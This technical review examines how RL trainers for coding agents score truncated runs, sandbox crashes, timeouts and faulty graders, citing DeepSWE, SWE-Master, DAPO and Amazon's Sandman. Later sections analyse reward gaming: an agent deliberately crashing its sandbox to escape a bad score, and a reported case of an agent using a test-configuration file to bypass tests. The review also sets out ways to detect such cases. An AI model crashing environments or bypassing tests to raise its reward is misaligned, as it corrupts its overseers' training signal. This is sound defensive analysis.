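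Each training step ran 64 tasks eight times each, using 512 containers at once. The trainer applied what Together AI calls compact filtering, which masks any run that fills the context window, reaches the maximum number of steps or takes more than 20 minutes. The 20 minutes include both the model's writing and the execution of its commands, so a slow machine can cause a timeout. This was a real risk, since parallel experiments had at one point started so many containers that they crashed the Docker service managing them, and the team moved to a larger cluster system. A slow machine is therefore a reason to mask timeouts but not runs that reach the step limit, since it doesn't make an agent take more steps.

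The recipe gives a run no weight in the loss if the agent runs out of time, but counts it as a failure, with a score of 0, if the tests on the submitted patch take longer than five minutes. The official benchmark allows 30 minutes for the tests.

The harm from the five-minute rule depends on what causes the delay. If a project's tests take six minutes whatever the patch, all eight runs score 0 and the task contributes nothing to the update. If the tests normally take just under five minutes, machine load determines which correct patches score 1, and the zeros given to the others are the reward noise that filtering is supposed to remove. If the patch itself sends the tests into an endless loop, 0 is the correct score. A trainer can distinguish slow tests from a looping patch by timing the tests on a known-correct patch before training.

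Together AI gives two reasons for compact filtering, and the first concerns undeserved rewards more than unfair penalties. An agent may write a correct patch by accident in its first ten steps, fail to realise it, and edit unrelated files until it reaches a limit. If the trainer graded the final state and the tests passed, all those aimless edits would receive a positive advantage. The team argues that reward would eventually collapse as this behaviour built up. Rewarding only deliberate submissions should instead encourage the agent to test its patch until it is confident enough to submit.

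Masking unsubmitted runs withholds both reward and penalty, but the argument supports only withholding the reward. Scoring every unsubmitted run as 0 would also avoid rewarding accidental success, and unlike masking, it would discourage the aimless editing. Justifying masking over a score of 0 requires a further argument, such as DAPO's about sound work cut short or the one about slow machines.

The evidence is an ablation on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, trained with and without the filter. Together AI concludes from the training curves that filtering prevents or delays reward collapse. The write-up gives no final scores for the two versions and mentions no repeated runs. It also doesn't include a version that scored truncated runs as 0 regardless of their patches, which would have separated the effect of withholding the reward from the effect of withholding the penalty.

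The second reason for filtering is that it cuts excessive thinking within each step and encourages longer work across steps. In a run with the filter, the average response became shorter and the number of steps rose. But there is no matching curve for a run without the filter, and other recipes also increased the number of steps by other means. Golubev and colleagues penalised long runs instead of masking them, and their average number of steps also grew in the second stage of training, after they doubled the maximum number of turns and lengthened the context window.

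### The objection that masking removes pressure

kalomaze's case against filtering rests on the difference between training and use. Nobody filters a deployed model's outputs by whether they ended in time. If training counts only the runs that finished, it improves the model on a selected part of its own behaviour, while users receive all of it. This is what the post means by "the absence of pressure": a model has no reason to avoid a situation that never affects its updates.

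The post also considers a defence of the filter. If a trainer combines it with DAPO's graded penalty, the penalty could shorten answers until hardly any reach the limit. The filter would then rarely apply, and the selected runs would be almost the same as the full set. kalomaze accepts this as the best case but points out that the penalty might be too weak to achieve it, and that many public implementations of DAPO keep the filter without the penalty. In those implementations, nothing in the reward shortens answers.

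The post cites Open-R1, Hugging Face's open attempt to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, as a warning. Its developers wrote that overlong filtering was essential for stability, especially when the trainer reused a batch for more than one update. They then saw reward rise during training while scores on separate tests got worse, and suspected a mismatch between the training and test problems, perhaps in difficulty. kalomaze suspects the filter caused the drop. Harder problems usually need longer reasoning, so masking the longest answers removes more of the training signal from the hardest problems.

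The Open-R1 developers later announced another solution: raising the number of prompts per batch from 32 to 128. kalomaze reads their plots differently. On one dataset, the run with a batch of 64 collapsed and the run with 128 had not yet, but on another, the run with 64 stayed stable while the one with 128 seemed to be starting to decline. kalomaze concedes that too many variables are confounded to show that masking was at fault. Batch size, data and the reuse of batches could each explain a decline, and no run changed only the filter. The Open-R1 runs therefore show that training reward can rise under filtering while the model gets worse, but they do not establish why.

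Golubev and colleagues raise a similar concern about software agents. When they trained agents at the cloud company Nebius, very long runs were often caused by the agent getting stuck repeating itself. If those runs are discarded, the agent is not penalised for looping and may loop more often as training continues. They base this on their experience and do not report a comparison between discarding the runs and keeping them.

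One argument against penalising truncated runs is that the penalty is noisy. It helps only if it falls mostly on behaviour the developer wants less of, but a limit stops good runs as well as bad ones. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied truncated runs from a software agent built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of the agent's runs were truncated. When the researchers graded the patches from those runs anyway, 24.3% already resolved the issue. The agent had often finished the repair but kept writing and revising tests because it was not confident enough to submit, or had written tests so strict that its own correct patch failed them.

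These figures imply that if the trainer scores every truncated run as 0, about 5% of all runs get a 0 despite containing a correct patch, and about 15% get one for a patch that doesn't work. Masking all truncated runs therefore removes roughly three deserved penalties for every undeserved one. This ratio somewhat overstates the case for the penalty, because some of the failing patches might have become correct with more time. How many depends on the agent and the limit. For the same agent, Song and colleagues found that raising the turn limit at test time from 25 to 150 solved many more issues, with little further gain beyond 125. For DeepSWE, by contrast, Together AI found that raising the context limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens added at most two percentage points.

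Penalizing runs that reach a length limit steadily shortens the agent's work, because the limit always catches the long runs. Calling this noise is slightly misleading, since random errors in the reward cancel out over many groups and this effect does not. Whether it is an error depends on whether the limit is part of the task, as Pardo and colleagues argued. If the agent will face the same limit in use, it fails its user when it runs out of steps, and in that case kalomaze is right that the training signal should reflect the failure. If users will allow five times as many steps, a zero at the training limit makes the agent hurry for no benefit.

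### Experiments that changed only the filter

In their *EasyPPO* experiments, Zhou and colleagues tested whether to exclude truncated answers from training. PPO trains a critic alongside the policy, so they compared excluding these answers from both networks' updates, from the policy's alone, and from neither. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 generated coding problems that award partial scores. Each update used 512 answers, 32 for each of 16 problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. As in DAPO, each run was a single answer. All three versions started from the same fine-tuned model and spent 30 steps training only the critic. They then repeated the comparison on mathematics problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

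| Truncated answers excluded from | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Neither network | Reward collapses repeatedly | Reward rises at first |
| Policy and critic | Truncation approaches 100%; overall reward stays low | Truncation rises; training and test scores decline |
| Policy only | Highest overall reward and most stable, with a spike in truncation near step 160 | Matches no filtering at first, then collapses |

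In the coding run that excluded truncated answers from both networks, the average reward of completed answers rose while fewer and fewer answers were completed. Filtering can hide this decline. If only 5% of answers finish, with an average reward of 0.6, and the rest score zero, the overall average is 0.03, but a developer who plots only completed answers would think the run is going well.

The result agrees with the derivation in *EasyPPO*, under which dropping failed runs optimises reward conditional on completion. But the derivation doesn't fully explain why truncation rose in both experiments, since an objective with no term for completion would allow it to rise or fall. One possible cause is that longer reasoning tends to get higher reward, so answers lengthen, with no penalty for reaching the limit. Another is the incentive described earlier to leave an answer unfinished when it is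 going badly, although a good critic should weaken it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

DAPO masks truncated answers only after computing the advantages, so its rule corresponds to excluding them from policy training alone, which did best on the coding problems. The climb towards 100% is a reason for caution about dropping truncated runs before the trainer computes the baseline, and about training a critic only on completed runs, but it is much weaker evidence about DAPO's order of operations.

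Excluding truncated answers from the policy alone also didn't improve scores on every benchmark. Comparing each method's best checkpoint, Zhou and colleagues report that filtering raised the coding score from 12.90 to 13.91 but lowered the AIME 2024 score from 64.06 to 60.73. The *DAPO* table shows a gain of six points on the same competition. The two experiments differ in model, algorithm and length limit, so they don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general claim that masking improves results.

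Part of the remaining instability comes from the critic. Keeping truncated answers in its training data means keeping their noisy rewards, and the critic's expected squared error on a prompt $s$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(V(s)-R)^2\big] = \big(V(s)-\mathbb{E}[R]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(R)$$

The first part shrinks as the critic learns, but the second remains and can be large on prompts where some answers finish and others don't. If completed answers to a prompt always score 0.8 but a quarter of all answers are truncated and score 0, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.35, compared with zero if every answer finished. Such prompts then have the largest effect on the critic's updates, even when its prediction is already accurate.

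The EasyPPO method divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. It also splits the critic's batch into four smaller ones, so that clipping an extreme gradient affects fewer answers. With these changes and the policy-only filter, Zhou and colleagues saw no collapse in any of their experiments. When they repeated the coding experiment with three different starting points for the critic, none of the three EasyPPO runs collapsed, while two of the three runs with the policy-only filter and an ordinary critic did.

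The three-way comparison has one run per option on each task, so the finding about excluding truncated answers from both networks rests on only two runs. Skywork's earlier experiment on mathematical answers gives it some support, since truncation also rose there when truncated answers were dropped. But if two out of three runs of one method collapse and the third doesn't, a single run per method can't reliably rank methods that differ by a point or two.

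Zhou and colleagues also trained a model closer to the agents discussed here, one that answers questions by calling a search engine over several turns. They compared ordinary PPO with and without the policy-only filter, under a limit of 4,096 tokens. The filtered version reached a higher best score, 41.74 against 39.48, but both versions later fell to nearly zero on all seven test sets. They did not test excluding truncated runs from both networks on this task.

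He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They ran DAPO's other techniques with overlong filtering, with the graded penalty, and with neither. Filtering produced the longest responses, which they attribute to the lack of a penalty. The graded penalty produced the shortest, and they believe it also restricted exploration. Neither method improved accuracy in this setting.

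The study's setup put the graded penalty at a disadvantage, though. The penalty increased over an interval of 2,048 tokens, so with the study's usual limit of 3,072 it would have begun at 1,024, a third of the way to the limit. In the original DAPO settings, it begins four-fifths of the way to the limit. A penalty that covers most of the permitted range is likely to shorten answers that were not at risk of truncation.

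He et al. propose giving long answers less weight. They find that the variance of an answer's gradient grows roughly in proportion to its length, because every token adds randomness. Within a group, their method weights each answer in proportion to $L^{-\alpha}$, where $L$ is the answer's length in tokens and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, then rescales the weights to a constant sum. At $\alpha = 1$, an answer of 3,000 tokens gets a third of the weight of an answer of 1,000. A truncated answer keeps its low reward and still discourages truncation, but it can't dominate the update. Adding this weighting to DAPO's dynamic sampling and clipping raised accuracy on CountDown to 0.913.

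The researchers describe the weighting as unbiased. That holds if an answer's expected gradient doesn't depend on its length, which is doubtful when the longest answers fail more often than the others. Reducing the weight of long answers also reduces the pressure against truncation, whereas masking removes it entirely.

Some developers still mask overlong answers for DAPO's original reason, which is to avoid noisy penalties on unfinished reasoning. Zhou and colleagues cite NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade, a reasoning model whose trainer excludes these answers during a stage of mathematics training with a 24,000-token limit.

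### Grading the work an agent leaves behind

A software agent stopped by a limit leaves a repository that the trainer can test like any other, whereas an unfinished mathematical answer usually contains nothing to check. Song and colleagues use a method they call forced submission. When a run reaches its limit of 150 turns, 108,000 tokens or 5,400 seconds, the trainer submits the code as it stands and runs the tests. The reward is 0.5 if the patch passes and 0 if it fails, compared with 1 or 0 for a patch that the agent submits voluntarily.

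Consider a group of eight in which three runs submit patches that pass and three submit patches that fail. Two more reach the limit, one with a patch that would pass and one without. The treatments give these advantages, before any division by the standard deviation:

| Treatment of the two truncated runs | Submitted pass | Submitted failure | Truncated, patch passes | Truncated, patch fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
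| Grade with full credit | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Score both as 0 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Mask, with 0 in the baseline | +0.625 | −0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Grade with half credit | +0.56 | −0.44 | +0.06 | −0.44 |
| Grade, then subtract 1 at the limit | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −1.25 |

DeepSWE and SWE-Master compare each run's reward with the average reward of the other runs in its group. In a group of eight, this makes every advantage 8/7 as large as it would be if the average included the run itself, and doesn't change its sign.

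Full credit gives the aimless successes that worried Together AI the same reward as deliberate ones. Half credit gives them an advantage near zero in this group, but that advantage depends on how hard the task is. If none of the six submitted patches had passed, the truncated success would have an advantage of +0.44 and would be the only thing the agent could learn from. Under masking or a plain zero, the agent would learn nothing from that group. If all six had passed, the same truncated success would have an advantage of −0.31. Half credit therefore encourages persistence on tasks the agent can barely solve and discourages it on tasks the agent usually finishes in time.

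Song and colleagues compared three ways of handling truncated runs, using the same kind of multi-turn agent on much the same type of task. When truncated runs earned 0, the average reward declined and training eventually collapsed. When they applied DeepSWE's rule, which they describe as setting the reward to 0 and masking the loss, the reward also fell steadily until training collapsed. With forced submission and half credit, the reward grew and runs became longer. The second result contradicts Together AI's finding that masking protects against collapse.

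SWE-Master attributes its disagreement with DeepSWE to differences in the starting model and the data. DeepSWE's training began without any fine-tuning on demonstrations and used one comparatively easy collection of tasks. SWE-Master's model first learned from long demonstrations by stronger models and then trained on a more varied set of tasks. Masking never penalises a model for testing until it runs out of turns, so it would do more harm to a model that already tends to do this. That explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it, for instance by applying masking to an agent trained without the demonstrations. SWE-Master's own method also differs from masking in both penalising failed truncated runs and rewarding successful ones, and either change could have prevented the collapse.

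Half credit can also encourage an agent to keep working until just before the limit if it knows how many steps remain. SWE-Master's environment reports this number after every turn. Suppose the current patch has a 60% chance of passing and further testing would raise this to 80%. Submitting now gives an average reward of 0.6 and running into the limit gives 0.4, but continuing to test and submitting on the last permitted turn gives 0.8, because the reward doesn't penalize the extra turns. The trained agent behaved much like this. In evaluation, with a limit of 150 turns, its runs clustered between 120 and 140, whereas the model before reinforcement learning tended to submit earlier.

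The rule of Golubev and colleagues does charge for those turns. They adapted DAPO's graded penalty to agents by counting steps in place of tokens. Once a run passes a threshold $L_{\text{thr}}$, each further step costs an equal share, and a run that reaches the maximum $T_{\text{max}}$ has lost a full point:

$$R_{\text{length}}(\tau) = \frac{L_{\text{thr}} - |\tau|}{T_{\text{max}} - L_{\text{thr}}} \qquad \text{for } |\tau| \ge L_{\text{thr}}$$

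For example, with a threshold of 60 steps and a maximum of 80, each step after the sixtieth lowers the reward by 0.05, so another test is worth running only if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. The last row of the table shows the effect at the limit, assuming that the trainer grades the unsubmitted patch. A looping run that solves nothing scores one point lower than an ordinary failure, so the penalty discourages looping even in groups where no run succeeds.

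The drawback is that a successful run ending at the limit gets no more reward than a quick failure. On a task that needs 80 steps, the agent would get the same reward for submitting a wrong patch after ten. Golubev and colleagues reduced this risk in their second stage by doubling the maximum number of turns. The agent then took more steps per run and ended more runs with a submit command.

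## Container crashes, sandbox errors and tool timeouts

A run whose sandbox crashes usually leaves the trainer with nothing to test, unlike a run stopped by a limit. Several developers have published a rule for handling such runs, but few have published how often these crashes happen.

### How often sandboxes fail

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes an audit of a sample of early runs, about 16% of which contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. Before the audit, the developers had often seen training collapse or the reward rise very slowly while training the previous version of the model. They had blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort on its settings.

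Two faults account for much of that figure. The machines hosting the sandboxes had to download many large container images at once, and at peak times their disks were about 95% full. The process that deletes old images ran almost continuously and slowed the sandboxes so much that timeouts made 6–7% of all runs invalid. The developers began deleting images early if they were unlikely to be needed again soon, which cut disk use to about 60% and invalid runs to below 1%. The faulty environment variables described earlier had also corrupted the grader's verdict on 6–7% of samples, and fixing them cut that rate to below 1%. Overall, sandbox errors fell from about 16% to below 2%, and training collapses became about ten times rarer.

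The developers credit the sandbox repairs with making collapses rarer, but their report describes many other changes. They trained with PPO and gave its critic information that the agent never sees, such as the final test results. They varied the agent software the model worked in, and added rewards for partial progress and penalties for malformed tool calls. They also fixed a bug in how the trainer recorded the model's output, which had altered tokens in about 40% of samples in tasks of around 200 turns. No experiment changed only the sandbox, so it's unclear how much of the tenfold improvement came from the repairs.

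Under a simple model of random errors, training would not be expected to collapse. If the grader reversed 6.5% of verdicts at random, a correct patch would earn 0.935 on average and a wrong one 0.065, so the gap between them would shrink from 1 to 0.87. Learning would be slower and noisier, but updates would still favour correct patches on average. Errors that always affect the same tasks are worse, because if a task's verdict is always reversed, every update on it favours wrong patches. A bad environment variable could plausibly cause such errors, though the report does not break errors down by task. It also does not state what the trainer did with the timed-out runs.

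Amazon's figures cover more runs but are mostly narrower, measuring whether a run could get a working sandbox at all. Yan and colleagues report that their service, Sandman, created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 training runs, which they group into four campaigns.

| Campaign | Training runs × GPUs | Attempts to start an agent session | Availability per attempt | Availability after one retry |
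|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 × 16 | 81,102 | 99.73% | 99.98% |
| B | 16 × 16 | 42,409 | 96.98% | 99.65% |
| C | 35 × 64 | 453,155 | 91.16% | at least 96.69% |
| D | 39 × 16 | 1,036,028 | 69.5% obtained a sandbox | not reported |

The figures for campaigns A to C are estimates from logged failures. Campaign D looks worst partly because each retry counted as a new attempt. Twelve of its 39 training runs ran into outages in the service that approves new containers on the cluster. The other 27 got 99.7% of the sandboxes they requested.

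Campaign C's log contains 40,039 sandbox failures. In 39,834 of them, the cluster failed to create the sandbox, and in another 203 the sandbox was not ready in time. The other two were an eviction and a sandbox that the trainer could not reach. Nearly all the logged failures happened before the agent had issued a command, so the agent could not have caused them, and retrying or dropping them cannot reward it for crashing. The log does not count sandboxes that hung or returned wrong output while appearing healthy, and an agent is more likely to have contributed to those failures.

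Failures also came in clusters. The published counts imply that about 6% of first attempts failed in campaign C, but about 54% of retries did. In campaign A, the rates were about 0.25% and 9%. Evidently, outages often lasted until the retry. Runs of the same task often start together, so an outage tends to remove a whole group instead of one run from each of many groups. A trainer that discards incomplete groups therefore loses fewer groups than if the same number of crashes occurred at random.

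### What trainers do when there is no verdict

Song and colleagues keep about 13,000 container images on several machines, and hardware or storage faults sometimes stop a container from starting. They argue that these failures are unrelated to the model's behaviour and that counting them would add noise to training. Their trainer labels such runs CONTAINER_FAILED and gives them no weight in the loss, and it treats runs labelled SERVER_ERROR the same way.

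That argument holds for a container that never starts. But their definition of CONTAINER_FAILED covers infrastructure failures in general, including "environment crashes", so it appears to include a sandbox that crashes at step 80. If the agent's own command caused the crash by exhausting the memory, the stated reason for masking no longer applies, but the rollout would still get the same label. A sandbox that stalls instead of crashing may be treated differently. If the run continues until its 5,400-second limit, it counts as a timeout, and the trainer tries to grade whatever patch exists for half credit.

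The description is also unclear about whether the trainer drops or masks runs whose containers failed. The prose describes excluding them from the reward computation, which suggests dropping. The formula gives CONTAINER_FAILED a reward of 0 and then masks the loss, so that zero could still enter the baseline. The difference is large because each group contains only four runs, and each run is compared with the average of the others. Suppose two runs pass, one fails and one loses its container. If the trainer drops the lost run, each pass has an advantage of +0.5 and the failure has −1. If the zero stays in the baseline, the advantages are +0.67 for each pass and −0.67 for the failure.

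*GLM-5* gives much the same reason for its rule, described earlier, of dropping crashed runs and repeating valid ones when more than half of the group is valid. The developers do not publish their list of failure reasons or how often each occurs. They report that the rule improves stability but give no comparison run to support this claim. Yan and colleagues also cite LEGO-RL, a 2026 training system for coding agents by Du and colleagues, as handling environment failures, but they do not describe its rule.

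A separate mechanism in *GLM-5* handles failures in the servers that generate the model's text. Each server sends a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to the software that coordinates the runs. When a server becomes unhealthy, that software shuts it down and sends retried requests to a healthy one. The reward needs no adjustment, because the agent's files are still in the sandbox and the run can continue. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar system that saves the record of the run after each tool call, so that another machine can continue from it if the one generating text fails.

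When a request to the model is retried, the server may already have generated an answer that never reached the agent, and the second request may produce a different one. If the trainer kept both, it could reward or penalise text that had no influence on the run. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a framework that connects existing agent software to a trainer, therefore looks for requests with identical prompts within a run and keeps only the last.

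Amazon's trainer retries a grading when it detects an infrastructure failure, and it samples a new run if the retries produce no verdict. It scores a run 0 when the tests fail or the patch cannot be applied. During campaign D, the software behind the agents also had bursts of errors, some of which coincided with failures in the cluster's approval service. The trainer retried the affected sessions too and never scored them 0.

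Resampling does not help when the task itself makes the failure likely. In a check of 280 tasks, Yan and colleagues allowed 120 seconds for a grading sandbox to become ready, including the time to download its image, and nine tasks produced no verdict. Rerunning one of those tasks would require the same download and could fail the same way, so tasks with large images would gradually drop out of training. Yan and colleagues now set the time limit separately for each job.

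Pu and colleagues either score a failed run as 0 or discard it, depending on the cause. They trained an agent on AppWorld, a benchmark in which it operates simulated everyday applications by writing Python. If the agent's code loops forever or uses up its own memory allowance, the run scores 0. If the environment server reports an internal fault, the trainer drops the run before computing the baseline. Such faults include a crashed worker process and a worker killed because another run on the same machine had used up the memory.

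For software repair, however, they give −0.2 to any run that ends without a patch to test, whether it crashed, timed out, produced no patch or produced one that does not apply. They wanted to distinguish producing nothing from producing a wrong patch. They do not say whether crashes caused by the server are exempt.

The penalty looks small, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can make it large. The software repair groups contain sixteen runs. If fourteen submit patches that fail the tests and two crash, the crashes have an advantage of about −2.65 and the failed patches about +0.38. A penalty of −1 would give the same numbers, because the rewards in the group differ only between crashes and failed patches. If four runs pass, ten fail and two crash, a crash has an advantage of about −0.94 and a failed patch about −0.50. The penalty is therefore strongest on tasks the agent cannot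 yet solve.

### Faults that leave an ordinary score

A rule for crashed runs does not cover faults that don't cause a crash. In Amazon's sandboxes, a small program runs the agent's commands and reads each command's exit status, the number that indicates success or failure, from a marker in the output. In the version used for all four campaigns, a marker that arrived in two pieces could make a failed command look successful. Yan and colleagues reproduced the error in all 200 attempts, using commands chosen to trigger it. Their records do not show how often it happened in training.

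An agent misled in this way might run a failing test, see it reported as passing, and submit its patch. The final tests would reject the patch, and the run would score 0 with no sign of an infrastructure problem. That score is correct for the patch, but the training update also discourages the reasonable decision to submit after a passing test.

Another bug was in an early version of the editing tool, which read at most the first 2,000 lines of a file, so saving an edit could delete the rest. In a reproduction, 408 edits deleted a total of 655,315 lines. Here too, the agent could make a sensible change and score zero because the tool had deleted other lines.

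A patch can also fail to apply for reasons unrelated to the agent. Some task images come with edits already in the repository, and these can end up in the extracted patch. If a patch does not apply, Amazon's grader now undoes the image's edits and tries again. In a short validation run with 640 gradings, 165 needed this retry, all on six tasks. The agent attempted those tasks 168 times and passed 72 times, so at least 69 correct patches would have scored 0 without the retry.

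Yan and colleagues list 41 operational incidents, one of which directly produced incorrect scores of zero. A defective grading sandbox went back into use three times and returned four false failures before the software deleted it. The team never found the cause, but they now retire a sandbox when its verdict contradicts an earlier verdict on the same patch. This cannot catch a fault on a patch that no other sandbox has graded. In another incident, a file-reading tool cut off results but still reported success.

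Even when a sandbox works, its settings can determine whether a correct patch passes. Of 2,401 known-correct patches in a collection called SWE-Gym, 115 passed or failed depending on conditions such as network access, processor limits or memory. A developer can find many of these problems before training by checking that the known-correct patch passes and an empty patch fails. Amazon's check took 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task.

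Evidence is mixed on whether fixing such faults improves the trained model. Pu and colleagues report that similar training recipes levelled off at about 47% of AppWorld tasks before they stabilised their environment and 73–74% afterwards. They cannot tell how much of the gain came from removing false failures and how much from losing fewer runs. Amazon's controlled comparison used six pairs of training runs to test the original grading system against one that added task checks, reused sandboxes and access control. Models trained with the new system scored 2.33 percentage points lower on held-out tasks, with a 95% interval from −4.22 to −0.43. The new system also removed three training tasks and made about half of all gradings wait for a sandbox, so the comparison cannot show which change lowered the scores or whether more accurate grading helped.

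### Timeouts that the agent reads as text

A command timeout does not end the run, so it still affects training through the run's ordinary score, even if the trainer drops every crashed run.

Suppose half of the runs on a task start the complete test suite and hit a command timeout, while the other half test only the relevant module. The timeout uses up time, so only 40% of the runs that hit it pass, compared with 60% of the others. In a large group, the baseline is 0.5, and the average advantage is −0.1 for runs with the timeout and +0.1 for those without. The agent learns to prefer the narrower test even without a rule about timeouts.

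GRPO applies the −0.1 equally to every token in the run, so a single group isn't enough to single out the slow command. Over many groups, the penalty accumulates on commands that regularly lower the score, while sensible commands appear in both good and bad runs. A critic can locate the loss faster. If its prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.4 after the timeout, the command that caused the delay gets a negative advantage whatever happens later. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* cites this ability to penalise individual tool calls as one reason for choosing PPO. Its reward rules also directly penalise calls that fail because of missing or incorrect arguments.

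An agent isn't penalised for timeouts if they push the whole run over its time limit and the trainer masks the run, as DeepSWE's does. With a 300-second wait for each hung command and a 5,400-second limit for the run, eighteen hung commands are enough to reach the limit. An agent that wastes only a third of its time can still be penalised through a lower score.

Some timeouts are caused by an overloaded machine, not by the command. Zhou and colleagues, in their work on Belayer, stress that an environment failure can change what a training sample means as well as delay it. If a command that normally takes two seconds times out, the agent spends the rest of the run responding to a false observation, and may start searching for an endless loop that doesn't exist. The final score is then accurate for the patch, but a poor guide to how the agent would behave on a working machine.

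Whether to remove such runs depends on what the developer wants the agent to learn. Real machines sometimes produce errors too, and an agent that has never encountered one may give up too easily. Kuaishou's developers add brief command failures, missing dependencies and cut-off output when preparing their training data, so that the model learns to keep diagnosing the problem. They still repaired their sandboxes, which is compatible with adding errors because an agent can practise recovering from injected errors when the final grading is sound, but learns something false from a faulty grader.

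### Finding out who caused a crash

A crash label usually records where an error appeared, not what caused it. The table below shows what happens under each trainer's rule when a sandbox runs out of memory.

| Training set-up | The agent's process exhausts the memory and kills the sandbox | Something else on the machine kills it |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Masked, if labelled as a container failure | Masked |
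| *GLM-5* | Dropped, if recorded as an environment crash | Dropped |
| Yan and colleagues | Retried or resampled, if recognised as an infrastructure failure | Retried or resampled |
| Pu and colleagues, AppWorld | Scored 0 | Dropped |
| Pu and colleagues, software repair | Scored −0.2 | Scored −0.2, unless the server's faults are exempt |

Only the AppWorld rule explicitly separates the two causes, and it still scores the run 0 if the agent needed the memory for a correct solution. None of the exclusions applies when memory runs out during grading and the software records an ordinary test failure, as could happen with the Modin tasks described earlier.

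Pu and colleagues acknowledge that they use a heuristic to attribute faults to the agent or the server. The agent runs arbitrary code within the environment's own processes, and they know of no exact way to separate its effects from the server's. Blaming the agent for a server fault adds an undeserved zero to its results. The reverse mistake removes a deserved zero, so the remaining runs overstate the agent's ability.

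The second mistake can restore the incentive to crash that scoring crashes as 0 was meant to remove. Suppose the trainer wrongly drops a fraction $f$ of the crashes that the agent causes and scores the rest as 0. Let $V$ be the average reward of the runs it counts, and $q$ the chance that finishing from the current point would succeed. These are original calculations in the same simple model as before. A crash has an expected advantage of $-(1-f)V$, and finishing has $q-V$, so crashing is better whenever

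$$q < fV$$

If the trainer attributes every crash correctly, $f$ is 0 and crashing is never better than finishing. In the earlier task where the bug may be inside a compiled library, $V$ starts at 0.5 and finishing a library case succeeds 10% of the time. Crashing is then better in library cases if the trainer mislabels more than one in five of the agent's crashes. This again requires an agent that can recognise library cases and already crashes in some of them.

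Replaying the commands is probably the most direct way to find the cause of a single crash. The trainer starts a fresh sandbox from the same image and repeats the recorded commands without calling the model. If the crash came from a random machine fault that has a 2% chance of occurring in any run, the replay should crash only about 2% of the time, so a second crash at the same command is strong evidence that the commands are responsible. A replay is fairly quick because it skips the long waits for the model. If the trainer has saved the sandbox's state, as in the Belayer system of Zhou and colleagues, it can replay just the last few commands.

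A repeated crash does not show that the agent did anything wrong. The Modin tests, for example, would fail on every replay at 8 GiB. To find the cause, the trainer would also have to repeat the commands with more memory and run the known-correct patch at the original limit. If the known-correct patch crashes too, the memory limit is the problem. Replays are less informative when a command depends on the network, timing or chance.

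Comparing runs within a group requires nothing extra but gives weak evidence. Suppose three of eight runs start a large build, and the only two crashes are among those three. If crashes were random, this would still happen about 11% of the time (3/28). A trainer needs to combine many groups and compare runs from the same time and the same machines. Otherwise, an outage like those in campaign D could look like a change in the agent's behaviour.

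A better test of whether training is making crashes more common would run an old, frozen copy of the model beside the current one on the same tasks and machines. Both copies would face the same outages, so a lasting difference in their crash rates would have to come from the models' behavior. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,800 runs of each copy, at the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. Campaign C used almost 400,000 sandboxes for agent runs, so a large developer could run a test of this size. None of the developers in the table reports running one.

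Resource logs can narrow the cause further. Amazon reserves each sandbox's full memory allowance, so one sandbox should not be able to use memory reserved for another. If a sandbox exceeds its own limit, the cause is almost certainly a process inside it. High memory use was also unusual, with a sample of 198 sandboxes using an average of only 1.9% of the memory requested. A sudden rise right after a command would be good evidence that the command started the problem, but the log would not show whether a competent engineer would have run the same command.

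The documented cases of agents disabling their own sandboxes look accidental. They include the endless output and leftover processes described earlier. Yan and colleagues found that a sandbox blocked by leftover processes still passed its health check, so the trainer kept using it. Their software now ends the whole group of processes and tests the sandbox by running a command in it. Hangs were less common in later production runs. Pu and colleagues list endless loops, extreme request patterns and sequences that corrupt the environment's state among the failures their agent could cause.

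Agents have interfered with grading in ways that look more like exploitation. After the earlier Amazon agent used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests, Yan and colleagues searched 211,625 runs for similar files. They found ten among the passing runs used for training, and on inspection none had changed the verdict. None of their 41 incidents involves an agent crashing a sandbox to escape a bad score. However, the search for configuration files would not have found such a crash, and Pu and colleagues did not log how many runs their trainer dropped, so a gradual rise in that number would have gone unrecorded.

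## What training software does when a run raises an error

Pu and colleagues worked out a separate rule for each kind of failure. Where a report gives no rule, the training software still applies one, sometimes in a few lines that a programmer wrote to keep the job from stopping. When a program hits an error it can't handle, it raises an exception, abandoning the current operation and passing the error to the code that called it. That code can let the exception stop the whole job, or catch it and continue with a substitute value. If the substitute is a reward, it enters training like any other reward.

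### A broken grader that returns zero

A simple grader for a repair task might look like this:

```python
def grade(patch):
    try:
        return 1.0 if run_tests(patch) else 0.0
    except Exception:
        return 0.0
```

The third line returns 0.0 if the patch fails the tests. The last line returns 0.0 if the tests could not run, for example because the grading sandbox died or the connection dropped. The trainer receives the same number in both cases, so it cannot identify the broken gradings to retry, drop or mask them, and they are in effect scored as failures.

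The motive for writing the code this way is sensible, since one lost connection shouldn't stop a job that occupies hundreds of GPUs. The interface between grader and trainer can also encourage it. NVIDIA's *Task Verification*, from the documentation for its environment library NeMo Gym, explains that every server hosting a task implements a `verify()` function that returns a reward value. When there is no verdict, a programmer still has to return a number and will easily settle on zero.

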